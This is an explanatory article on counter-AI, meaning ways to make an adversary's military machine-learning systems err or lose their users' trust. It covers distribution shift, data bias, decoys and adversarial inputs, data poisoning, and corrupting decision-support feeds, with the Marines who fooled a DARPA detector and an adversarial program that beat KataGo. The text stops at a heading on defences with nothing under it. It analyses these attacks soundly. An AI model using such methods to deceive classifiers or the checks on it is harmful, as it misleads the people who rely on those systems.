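# Exploiting the errors, biases and unfamiliarity of an adversary's military AI

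## What the tactic is and why learning systems are open to it

Counter-AI is military action meant to make an adversary's AI systems fail, mislead their users or lose those users' trust. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a task from examples instead of having engineers write them. Armed forces use machine learning to pick out vehicles in drone footage, steer munitions in the last seconds of flight and sort intelligence for commanders. An opponent can try to interfere with each of these uses.

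The tactic is to find out where an adversary's software makes errors, then cause those errors at a useful moment. Jacob Simpson gave an early account of it in *Operations in deception* (2020), an essay for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence. He proposed using it against the "sensing grid", a planned chain of algorithms in which separate programs analyse images, text and radio signals, another combines their results into one picture of the battlefield, and others predict the enemy's next move and recommend a response. An error in one program passes to every program after it. Simpson also noted that nobody has real data from a war that has not happened, so engineers must simulate much of it, and the simulation reflects whatever their intelligence services believe about the enemy. He expected such a system to be least accurate in the opening phase of a conflict, before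 it had adjusted.

Simpson wanted to cause distrust more than any single error. A commander who second-guesses every recommendation loses the speed that justified the system. He thought one successful deception might permanently impair a commander's trust in the system, a large claim for which he cited no case. A later essay on hybrid counter-AI, also on The Forge, uses the term slightly more broadly, to include protecting one's own systems.

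### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "missile launcher", "lorry" or "empty ground". It learns from training data, in this case images that people have already labelled. Its parameters, the model's internal numbers, start out more or less random. The program labels a batch of images, a formula scores the answers against the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the error. After many thousands of rounds, the average error on the training images is small. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes this as minimising a loss function, usually followed by validation and testing before deployment. However, the usual test set consists of examples that the engineers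 held back from the same collection, so a good score shows only that the model works on images similar to those it was trained on.

A little notation makes the limit exact. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label. Let f be the classifier after training, so that f(x) is the label it assigns to x. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 0 if that label is correct and 1 if it is wrong. Let P be the training distribution: P(x, y) is the probability that the process behind the training data yields input x together with label y. The expected error of f under P is

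R(f; P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

where Σ means a sum over all possible pairs of input and label. Now let Q be the distribution of inputs and labels that the system meets in the field. The expected error there is

R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Both lines use the same classifier and loss, and only the weights differ. Training mainly reduces errors on inputs that P weights heavily. It does little about inputs that are rare under P, and nothing directly about inputs that P leaves out. Distribution shift is a difference between P, the distribution of the training data, and Q, the distribution of the data the system meets in use. The gap between the two errors can be no larger than the total variation distance between P and Q, which is half the sum of |Q(x, y) − P(x, y)| over all pairs. That distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common, in which case the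 bound guarantees nothing.

A detector's overall error rate can rise sharply when the mix of views changes, even if its error rate on each view stays the same. To use invented figures, suppose a detector is wrong on 5% of launchers seen from the side and 80% of launchers seen from above. If 95% of the training images are side views, its expected error on that mix is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 9%, and its makers can report 91% accuracy. On an aircraft that sees 95% of its targets from above, the same detector's expected error is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80, or about 76%.

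*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classifies shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when snow covers a landscape that the training images show in summer. Under label shift, the same things occur at different rates. Under concept drift, the meaning of an input changes: a pickup truck that was civilian last year may carry a rocket launcher now. Adversarial shift is the military case, because an opponent picks the inputs to cause errors. In the notation above, the opponent chooses Q to make R(f; Q) as large as possible, within the limits of what can physically be painted, built or staged. The same work notes that in every case people outside the system have to notice the failure, diagnose it and retrain the system. In war, the opponent can exploit the failure until they finish.

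### The Air Force missile detector

The best-known military example dates from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

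The 90% that General Simpson reported was the program's confidence in its answers, only 25% of which were correct. He gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so the two figures do not show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Air Force Times, which dates the disclosure to 2021, later wrote of 25% accuracy "in real conditions". That goes further than Defense One's account, which describes a test with a second sensor.

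The gap between confidence and accuracy is arguably worse than the low accuracy, and General Simpson found it more worrying. A standard classifier computes a score for each category it was trained on and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. There is no share for "none of these", so those categories split the whole total even when the image is unfamiliar. If the image resembles one category more than the others in the features the model uses, that category's share can be very high. An operator who told the system to report only detections above, say, 80% confidence might have filtered out very few of the mistakes.

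The episode is weak evidence. It comes from an official's spoken summary, which gave no count of images and no description of the model. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the program can say which change caused the failure. The episode is also five years old, and a current detector with broader training data might do far better on the same pair of sensors. But the cause General Simpson named, the wrong training data, is still relevant.

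More recent Air Force results concern planning software. In DASH-2, an exercise in 2025, AI tools and human staff drew up plans for striking a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate that Breaking Defense (2025) calculated as 400 times faster. For the earlier DASH-1, the Air Force had claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than humans made. But Major General Robert Claude, who presented the DASH-2 results, said the software's plans were not necessarily all fully viable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reported that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options. These results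 neither confirm nor overturn the 25% figure, since drawing up a plan and recognising a missile are different tasks. They do suggest that the gains in speed have not removed the need to check the software's plans.

### Three weaknesses, and how they differ from human error

Writers on counter-AI tend to run three things together: ordinary error, data bias and failure on unfamiliar inputs. They give an opponent different openings.

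Ordinary error remains even when Q equals P. No useful detector scores perfectly on data of the kind it learned from. The mistakes can be repeated, because a typical image classifier, once its parameters are fixed, gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. An opponent who discovers that a certain net over a certain vehicle produces "empty ground" can use the net again. Discovering such an error is the hard part. Vassilev and colleagues grade attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and watch the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. They call black-box attacks the most practical, since these need only the interface that ordinary users have. That is true of a commercial service, but a targeting system on a closed military network offers no such interface, so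 the opponent has to capture a copy, recruit a source or guess.

An attacker can more easily guess a military model's weak spots if the model was adapted from a civilian one. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, pointed out that the large models on which others build are few and often public. A force that wants to save money can adapt such a model to its own targets with a smaller set of images, a technique called transfer learning. This changes only a small part of the network, so the military version is likely to keep weak spots that anyone can look for by downloading the public one.

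Data bias is a systematic skew in training data that makes a system rely on misleading cues or perform worse on some cases. If nearly every photograph of a launcher in a collection shows it on a concrete pad, a model trained on that collection learns to treat concrete as evidence of a launcher, because doing so lowers its average error. It will do well on photographs held back from the same collection and badly on a launcher in the woods. Military collections are prone to this. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted by Defense One, traced brittleness to training sets with too much imagery from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers can't send a crew to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, the way a carmaker can send out vehicles to photograph more pedestrians, so they fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. An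 opponent who knows what a rival's satellites and drones usually photograph can make a fair guess at the skew without access to the model.

The remaining weakness is to inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs can expose brittleness, the tendency of a system that performs well in familiar conditions to fail sharply when they change. CNA, an American research organisation, gave two examples in a 2020 report. Programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level flounder if someone adds a single row or column to the board. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination that CNA says was absent from its training set. The crash killed the driver, though nobody had tried to deceive the car. An audit can reveal biased data by measuring the skew, but it is harder for either the data's owners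 or their opponent to list what the data leaves out altogether.

People also make all three kinds of mistake. In *AIs are only human*, retired Air Marshal John Harvey argues that each kind of error in a language model has a parallel among human experts, beginning with the specialist who is confident and wrong. The parallel works well for single errors, though Harvey writes about language models, not target detectors. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in IEEE Spectrum that some machine errors have no human counterpart. Researchers have altered an image of a turtle so that a classifier labels it a rifle, and no ordinary deception would convince an intelligence officer of that. A human adviser's sense of what might fool a person is therefore a poor guide to what will fool the software.

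The difference is larger when many observers look at the same thing. If five lookouts each miss a camouflaged launcher one time in five, independently of the others, all five miss it with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 attempts. If five drones instead carry copies of one model with the same error rate and receive the same view, they all miss it one time in five. If the opponent already knows that the camouflage beats this model, the whole fleet misses the launcher every time. Feldman and colleagues warned that relying on one "best" model creates a "predictable single point of failure", and recommended using a variety of models and rebuilding them regularly.

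The arithmetic somewhat overstates the advantage of human lookouts. Soldiers from one school share habits, and a good ruse has often fooled a whole headquarters. Drones never see a target from exactly the same angle, so a disguise that fools one may fail against another. Using different models helps only partly, because an input designed against one network often fools others with similar training. Still, human lookouts will always differ in ways an army cannot remove, while copies of a program are identical unless someone changes them.

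### Four routes of attack

An opponent can exploit these weaknesses cheaply, without special equipment, by behaving unexpectedly. The system and its sensors work normally, but the soldiers, ships or aircraft in front of them do something absent from the training data, or something just short of what the system treats as a warning. Jacob Simpson gives an example of the second kind, in which an enemy's warning software treats a sudden rise in Australian transport flights as a sign of coming attack. If Australia learns the threshold, it can prepare while keeping its flights below it. Whoever uses the tactic must therefore know the threshold, or at least have a sound idea of what the software classes as normal.

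Decoys and adversarial inputs put something false in front of the sensor. A decoy is a false target that imitates the look, heat, radar return or radio emissions of a real one, and a good decoy fools people as well as machines. An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make a trained system give a wrong answer, though it may look harmless or merely odd to a person. Danks gives the example of pieces of tape that make an autonomous vehicle swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign. Because the position of the tape matters, such errors seldom happen by accident, but Danks points out that armed forces send autonomous systems into the very places where the enemy controls the surroundings and has time to prepare. The stripes painted on trucks in Ukraine are a similar attempt to confuse AI-guided drones. Decoys can also be useful without exploiting any flaw in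 recognition. An article in Defence Connect, an Australian defence publication, notes that they can use up a weapon's limited ammunition even when its AI-led sensor is very capable.

Data poisoning means placing corrupted examples in the data from which a system will learn, so that the fault is already present when the system is deployed. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest cases to computer security, where the targets were software that generated signatures for worms (2006) and spam filters (2008). Later experiments have extended the method to many other kinds of model. An attacker normally needs access to the data, but Simpson proposed avoiding this by using ordinary strategic deception to give the enemy false beliefs about Australian tactics, which the enemy's own engineers would then build into their simulations. He also considered systems that go on learning in service, where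 a gradual build-up of unusual activity could lead the software to treat that activity as normal. A model whose parameters are fixed is not vulnerable to this gradual method, but it also cannot correct itself, so its owner has to choose between the two risks.

The last route is to corrupt the information that reaches a decision-support system, without touching the model itself. A decision-support system is software that sorts information and recommends assessments, targets or actions to a human commander. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Machine learning has since let them take in far more information. The paper's example is MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship-tracking signals and social media posts. An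 attacker can insert false information into any of these streams. The algorithms may then work as intended and still give the commander a false picture.

Danks regards this as the main danger, greater than any attack on the decision-making system itself. A person watching one drone feed will probably notice if the software has labelled a turtle as a rifle, but a person who receives only a finished assessment from thousands of feeds doesn't see the image. The original may no longer exist, because some sensors pass on only what their own software has flagged, and there may be no time to look at it. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse. As a precaution, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the US Air Force's battle-management programmes, favours narrow uses in which officers still have a fair intuition of what the result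 should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This gives up part of the appeal of large systems, which is that they handle more than any officer could.

### The precedent of chaff

Deceiving an enemy's sensors is much older than machine learning. In July 1943 British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of metallised paper strips, cut to about half the wavelength of the German radar sets, and the echoes from the strips hid the aircraft. Britain had held this chaff back for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy it, and German engineers later found ways to tell a fast aircraft from drifting foil. Counter-AI involves the same trade-off, because using a trick reveals it. Defence Connect lists the obvious defences, adding adversarial examples to the training data and combining several kinds of sensor, and expects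 attackers to find new methods in response.

Adversarial inputs differ from chaff in what the operator sees. Chaff exploits the physics of the sensor. The radar picked up real echoes, and a crew whose screen had filled with them knew at once that something was wrong, even if they could do nothing about it. With an adversarial input, the signal is clear, and the attack exploits how the software has learned to interpret it. The operator may see an uncluttered screen with one wrong label and a high confidence score, much as the Air Force's detector reported 90% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

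## Beating a detector by acting strangely: a trial with US Marines and an Australian proposal

Paul Scharre, a US Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts the best-known test of unexpected behaviour against a detector in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about how states compete over AI. The test was part of Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to tell a small infantry unit what was around it. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test in which robots and drones scouted ahead with cameras and radar, and Marines followed the results on handheld devices.

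### The trial

For six days, a squad of Marines walked in front of a robot to train its software to recognize people. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said he could hear them giggling the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The software detected none of the eight, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

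The somersaulting Marines were in full view, but their shape and movement matched nothing in the six days of training data, which showed people walking. This is a clear case of distribution shift. The box and the tree worked partly by hiding most of the human outline from the software. A sentry would still have caught the Marines behind them, knowing that boxes and fir trees don't move on their own. Software that has learned only what a walking person looks like can't make that inference.

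The trial was informal and lacked a baseline. Neither Task & Purpose nor Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) reports how often the software detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day, so it may have been poor at detecting any approach. The sample was also small. Only eight Marines took part, and four of them worked in pairs, so they made at most six separate approaches. If the software had a chance p of detecting each approach, independently of the others, it would miss all six with probability (1 − p)⁶, which is still about 5% when p is 0.39. The result would therefore be unlikely with a good detector, but plausible with one that catches a third of such approaches.

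The Marines also had an advantage that an enemy would lack, because they had supplied the training data and knew the software had learned from people walking. An enemy patrol would need good intelligence, luck or a systematic search for blind spots, like the one that later let an amateur beat a superhuman Go program.

The system's age also matters. Business Insider could not establish when the trial was held. A DARPA spokesperson told the outlet that it was an early prototype test and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

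Laboratory tests give better evidence on unfamiliar poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and vision models images of 51 objects, upright or rotated, and asked them to choose between two labels. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. The best of five specialised vision networks got 70.1%. GPT-4 and Claude also did markedly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. Nearly half of the rotated images had already fooled another network, which made the test somewhat harder for the networks. On the remaining rotated images, the best specialised network got 82%.

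Gemini's score suggests that somersaults might not get past a large current model, but a model of that size may not be able to run on the processor of a small robot or drone. The Marine trial is good evidence that people who know what a detector has learned can improvise a way past it within a day, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a newer detector.

### Two Australian essays

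Two essays on The Forge treat this kind of weakness as a basis for planning a campaign. Jacob Simpson's 2020 essay concerns the enemy's sensing grid. Boris Lopez's *A Case for Hybrid Counter-AI*, from June 2026, recommends deliberate absurdity.

Simpson frames his argument with the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, a model of combat decisions by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A force gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out. Its action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. A force that completes the loop faster than its enemy keeps changing the situation, so the enemy's responses arrive late. Armed forces want a sensing grid because it could run most of the loop at machine speed.

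Simpson proposes attacking the orient phase. In his simplified version, an algorithm in this phase sorts incoming data into clusters, using features such as the number of flights, ship movements and detected radar signals. It gives each new observation a probability of belonging to a cluster. Routine flights fall into a "normal behaviour" cluster, while a lone long-range patrol appears as an outlier that needs the commander's attention. An opponent who disrupts this sorting can hide an important movement among routine ones or fill the display with meaningless outliers.

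Because Australia cannot match American or Chinese spending on military AI, Lopez wants it to specialise in making other countries' systems unreliable. A full programme would take years, so he offers two stopgaps that he considers usable immediately, though he cites no trial of either. A "Data Desert" deprives the enemy's software of information through jamming, radio silence and the removal of military doctrine from public websites. "Inverse Logic" floods the software with behaviour that makes no sense, such as drones that imitate flocks of birds, decoys that fit no category and false fleet movements. He expects this to cause "analysis paralysis", in which every calculation takes excessive computing power and people have to take over.

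The claim about computing power is doubtful for image recognition. In the feed-forward networks common in that field, data passes once through a fixed series of layers. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that their processing time is the same however complex the image is. Such a network needs no more computation for a drone that flies like a starling than for one that flies like a drone. Planning software, by contrast, may have more possibilities to work through if it receives more false tracks. But most of the delay that Lopez hopes for would have to come from people.

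### From a strange act to a distrusted system

Together, the two essays imply a chain of effects. A strange act causes the software to produce a wrong or uncertain output, an officer spends time checking it, and after enough of these checks the commander stops relying on the software even when it is right. The chain can break at several points, starting with the first step, because the strange act may not cause a wrong or uncertain output.

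In the Marine trial, the software raised no alert, so an operator would have had nothing to check, and the enemy would have kept making decisions at full speed based on a false picture. That is very useful to a raiding party, but it does not slow the enemy down or cause distrust until the raid reveals the failure. To slow a headquarters, a force needs to cause errors that people notice, such as false alarms, low confidence scores or plainly ridiculous reports. It therefore has to choose, in any one operation, between hiding from the system and discrediting it.

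Human checking works because people handle strange images better than most software does, but they need time. When Ollikka and colleagues showed images for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, human accuracy on rotated objects fell towards the level of the networks. With no time limit, people took about two seconds per image. At that rate a thousand images take 33 minutes, and an analyst looking at cluttered footage without just two labels to choose from would need longer.

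The loss of tempo depends mainly on how many outputs people feel they must check. Let m be the time the software takes per report, h the time a person takes to check one, and c the share of reports that people check. If reports go through one at a time, the average time per report is

T = m + c · h

As an invented example, let m be one second and h one minute. If officers check 2% of reports, T is 2.2 seconds. If a few embarrassing errors lead them to check half, T rises to 31 seconds. The headquarters is now about fourteen times slower, although the software runs as fast as before. An opponent only has to cause enough errors to make officers check many more of the other reports.

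This kind of distrust can be reasonable. Suppose a system finds all ten missile launchers in an area and raises two false alarms. An alert is right ten times out of 12, or 83% of the time. If the enemy sets out 40 strange objects that the software mistakes for launchers, an alert is right ten times out of 52, or 19% of the time. The system still finds every launcher, but a commander would be foolish to fire on an alert alone. Once the enemy removes the objects, the figure returns to 83%, but the commander has no easy way of knowing that, so the distrust keeps doing damage without further effort from the enemy.

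There is little evidence on how real commanders react. Shortform's *Katrina Manson on 'Project Maven'* summarises an interview in which Manson, a journalist, describes the early days of the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. The first algorithms reportedly mistook trees for people and clouds for school buses, and operators stopped using them. This account is second-hand, and the errors were accidental. It supports Simpson's claim that errors drive users away, but it counts against his suggestion that a single deception might impair trust permanently, because the algorithms improved and Lopez now cites Maven as a leading example of AI in military use.

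Automation bias can also break the chain at the checking stage. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. A commander who trusts an AI in the same way will act promptly on a false picture. The side that deceived the AI then benefits from the error, but the commander doesn't lose speed or confidence until the consequences appear.

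Simpson and Lopez target speed because it is much of what the enemy wants from AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the pressure on armed forces to keep pace with a rival whose automated decisions are faster, even if they are bad. A force that has built its plans around machine speed can respond to deception by checking more and giving up the speed, or by keeping the speed and accepting the errors. More accurate software would ease this choice, but a commander has to decide with the software available at the time.

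### Whether centralised command is more exposed

Some American officials have argued that this choice would hurt Russia and China more than the United States. According to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a 2019 special operations conference, former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work believes Russia and China tend to see automation as a way to impose control from the top and bypass fallible subordinates, while the US military wants it to help individual pilots and junior sergeants. Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency added that rivals would accept more risk and might gain an early advantage from it. He expected them to struggle later because they give little authority to sergeants and other junior leaders.

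The reasoning is plausible. If one headquarters sends every unit the same false picture, the soldiers best placed to notice are those who can see the ground for themselves. An army that lets them act on what they see can correct the error locally, while an army that punishes departures from the plan has to wait for headquarters to find it. Losing trust in the software would also do more harm in the second army, because junior leaders who have never made their own decisions can't easily start when the software becomes suspect.

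However, this is American officials' description of Russia and China, and the report offers no Russian or Chinese evidence for it. Wager himself said that autonomy looks like an Achilles' heel for both sides. The two best-known failures so far, the Marine trial and the Air Force missile detector, involved American systems. Lopez describes the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services as having the same goal as China's strategy, which is faster, AI-driven decisions. China also has its own doctrine for attacking such systems. Local initiative helps only where a person is checking the system's output. A sergeant can overrule a bad map, but not the software inside a munition that has already been launched. Centralisation probably slows recovery from errors, but this does not show that it makes the software easier to fool.

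### What strange behaviour costs

Strange behaviour burdens the forces that perform it, although Lopez calls his stopgaps low-cost. A soldier can walk 300 metres in about four minutes, but somersaulting that far takes longer and leaves him in poor condition to watch, shoot or carry anything. A fleet's false movement burns fuel, tires crews and takes ships away from where they would be most useful. It may also confuse friendly forces who haven't been told about it, and telling them makes a leak more likely. Lopez acknowledges that his methods could damage credibility with allies, and that enemy software might respond to erratic inputs with aggressive, high-risk behaviour.

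The tricks are also conspicuous to people. Scharre wrote that a human would easily have seen through everything the Marines did, and a rolling soldier probably attracts a sentry's attention sooner than a crawling one. Posting one soldier beside the sensor would largely solve the problem. The tactic is therefore limited to situations where nobody is watching, as with unattended sensors, drones that choose their own targets, and headquarters that receive more video than their staff can view.

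Above all, a force reveals a strange behaviour to the enemy by using it, as happened with chaff. Engineers could film a squad doing somersaults in an afternoon and add the footage to the training data for the next version of the software. The defender's difficulty is the number of possible tricks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* describes collecting enough images of objects in unusual poses as a practical problem in itself, and poses are only one kind of strangeness. Scharre expects there will always be such edge cases because people keep adapting.

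The outcome then depends on which side works faster. The Marines needed a day to find their tricks, and a retrained detector could hardly reach every robot in the field that quickly. Retraining can also make the detector too sensitive. If it learns to raise an alarm at any moving bush, it will do so in every strong wind, and those false alarms would help an opponent trying to cause distrust.

### The war-elephants argument

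*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) compares combat AI with ancient war elephants, which were powerful, partly independent and liable to panic at anything new. In 266 BC the Macedonian king Antigonus Gonatas besieged the Greek city of Megara with elephants. The citizens covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them among the elephants, which fled. The siege collapsed, and Gonatas afterwards housed pigs with his elephants to get the elephants used to them. Enemies could also get used to elephants. At Gaza in 312 BC Demetrius placed elephants in front of his cavalry, but his opponents had met elephants before and rode around them.

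Feldman and Dant warned in 2019 against relying on a single model. With Dreany, of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, they now propose a remedy based on the mahout, the elephant's driver. Soldiers would supervise the weapons while separate operators watched the software. The operators would have several models with different structures or training data, and displays showing how each model was responding. If one model behaved oddly, they could switch to another, or turn the AI off and use conventional rule-based software. Against the Marines in the traffic circle, an operator might have noticed a box moving along the road and switched from the person detector to a simple motion alarm.

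This would weaken the tactic in two ways. A trick that fools one model might fail against its replacement. The operators also don't need to inspect every report, only to intervene when a model seems to be failing, so the share c in the formula above can stay small. Feldman and colleagues also claim that such teams could get inside the OODA loop of an enemy that relies on AI alone, but they have no trial to support this. Jamming could also cut the operators off, and for that case Feldman and colleagues propose a second AI trained to imitate them. That AI would face unfamiliar situations of its own.

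They also assert that combinations of people and machines outperform either alone, but in experiments the combinations have, on average, done worse than the better partner alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The gap was 0.35 in a later analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), although the combinations did beat people working alone.

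The average combines two opposite results, one of which favours the mahout. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the 2024 data, human-AI combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. The human is usually stronger when behaviour is strange. But the same operator also handles ordinary cases, where the software may be better and human interference does harm, so the operator has to tell the two kinds of case apart. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which resembles the division between operator and machine. They call that finding exploratory, and none of this work tested soldiers against an enemy trying to deceive them.

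One part of the design could help an opponent. Feldman and colleagues want the weapons to disengage immediately if many of the models show the same anomaly at once. This is a sensible protection against killing the wrong people. But an enemy who learns of the rule can make the weapons withdraw by behaving strangely in front of many of them at once, without having to fool the software into a particular mistake.

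## How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

The Marines improvised their tricks in a day, but an opponent with more time and a copy of the software can search for its faults systematically. The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program plays Go about as well as a beginner, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

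In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 points, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely the program is to win. KataGo then searches ahead through likely sequences of moves. "Visits" measure how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human.

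KataGo was a good test because it was strong and widely used. It had learned from over 56 million games, nearly all against itself, and many people had practised against it since 2019. Its training includes boards from 7×7 to 19×19, so it covers changes of size within that range, the kind of novelty that CNA found so damaging.

### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but they did not look at its parameters. They also kept KataGo unchanged, as the owners of deployed software often do. Their attacker began as a much smaller network with random parameters. It played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

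An untrained network loses every game to a superhuman one, so it learns little. The researchers therefore first trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the attacker won more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version. After it could beat the strongest network when that network played without search, they raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits.

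The first attacker exploited the rules of Go by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. However, the rule created a new weakness. In some positions any move is harmful and a player should pass, and another attacker learned to set up those positions. Repeating the main training against the patched program produced the attack that made the work famous.

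Training that attacker took about a million games, under 2% of the number used to train KataGo. The researchers estimate that it took 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. That is about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred of them.

The difference between average strength and worst-case strength can be written down. Let w(σ, π) be the share of games that an attacker σ wins against a program π when the players draw colours at random. The exploitability of π is

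E(π) = max w(σ, π) − ½

where the maximum runs over every possible attacker, and ½ is the share each side would win under perfect play. Ratings measure w against the usual opponents, for whom it is close to zero. Nobody can try every σ, but a single successful attacker gives a lower bound. A win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, when the largest possible value is 0.5.

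### The encirclement

The attack builds a trap in four steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it whenever it wanted.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker closes the last gap and captures the whole ring, which is large enough to decide the game.

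In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker placed the bait at move 20 and began the outer encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have escaped with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chances at above 99% most of the way through, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The Air Force's missile detector was similarly confident when it was wrong.

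In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the later defences, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to a lack of training data. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn how to evaluate them, and what it has learned about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well. This is distribution shift in a system that generates its own training data. More games of the same kind would add few rings, because neither side gains by making them.

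The attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best human players, but it loses to ordinary players because its skill is specific to KataGo. It gives away most of the board to build its trap, and a person can see the trap and capture the bait. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level.

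More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. With no search it lost all 1,000 games, and with 4,096 visits per move it lost 97.3% of another 1,000. In smaller tests of 50 games each, it lost 82% with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from lost games in which KataGo could still have won, and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

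### From the attacking program to a human player

The attacking program did much worse against Go programs it had not trained on. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and these programs often replied differently. Even the best human players almost never beat either program, so the attacker's few wins show that both share the flaw.

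A human adapted far better. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023). He studied the attacker's games and played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on that server. He lost the other game on points despite capturing the ring. He also beat the same program after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would normally make a top player almost certain to win. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

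Pelrine, a strong player, did not discover the flaw himself, but he understood the idea behind the attack well enough to use it against programs that nobody had trained an attacker against. Other players later used it against several leading Go programs. For a military opponent, this means that discovering a weakness and using it can require very different resources. For example, a laboratory may need a million trials to find a disguise that a patrol could learn in an afternoon.

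### Three defences

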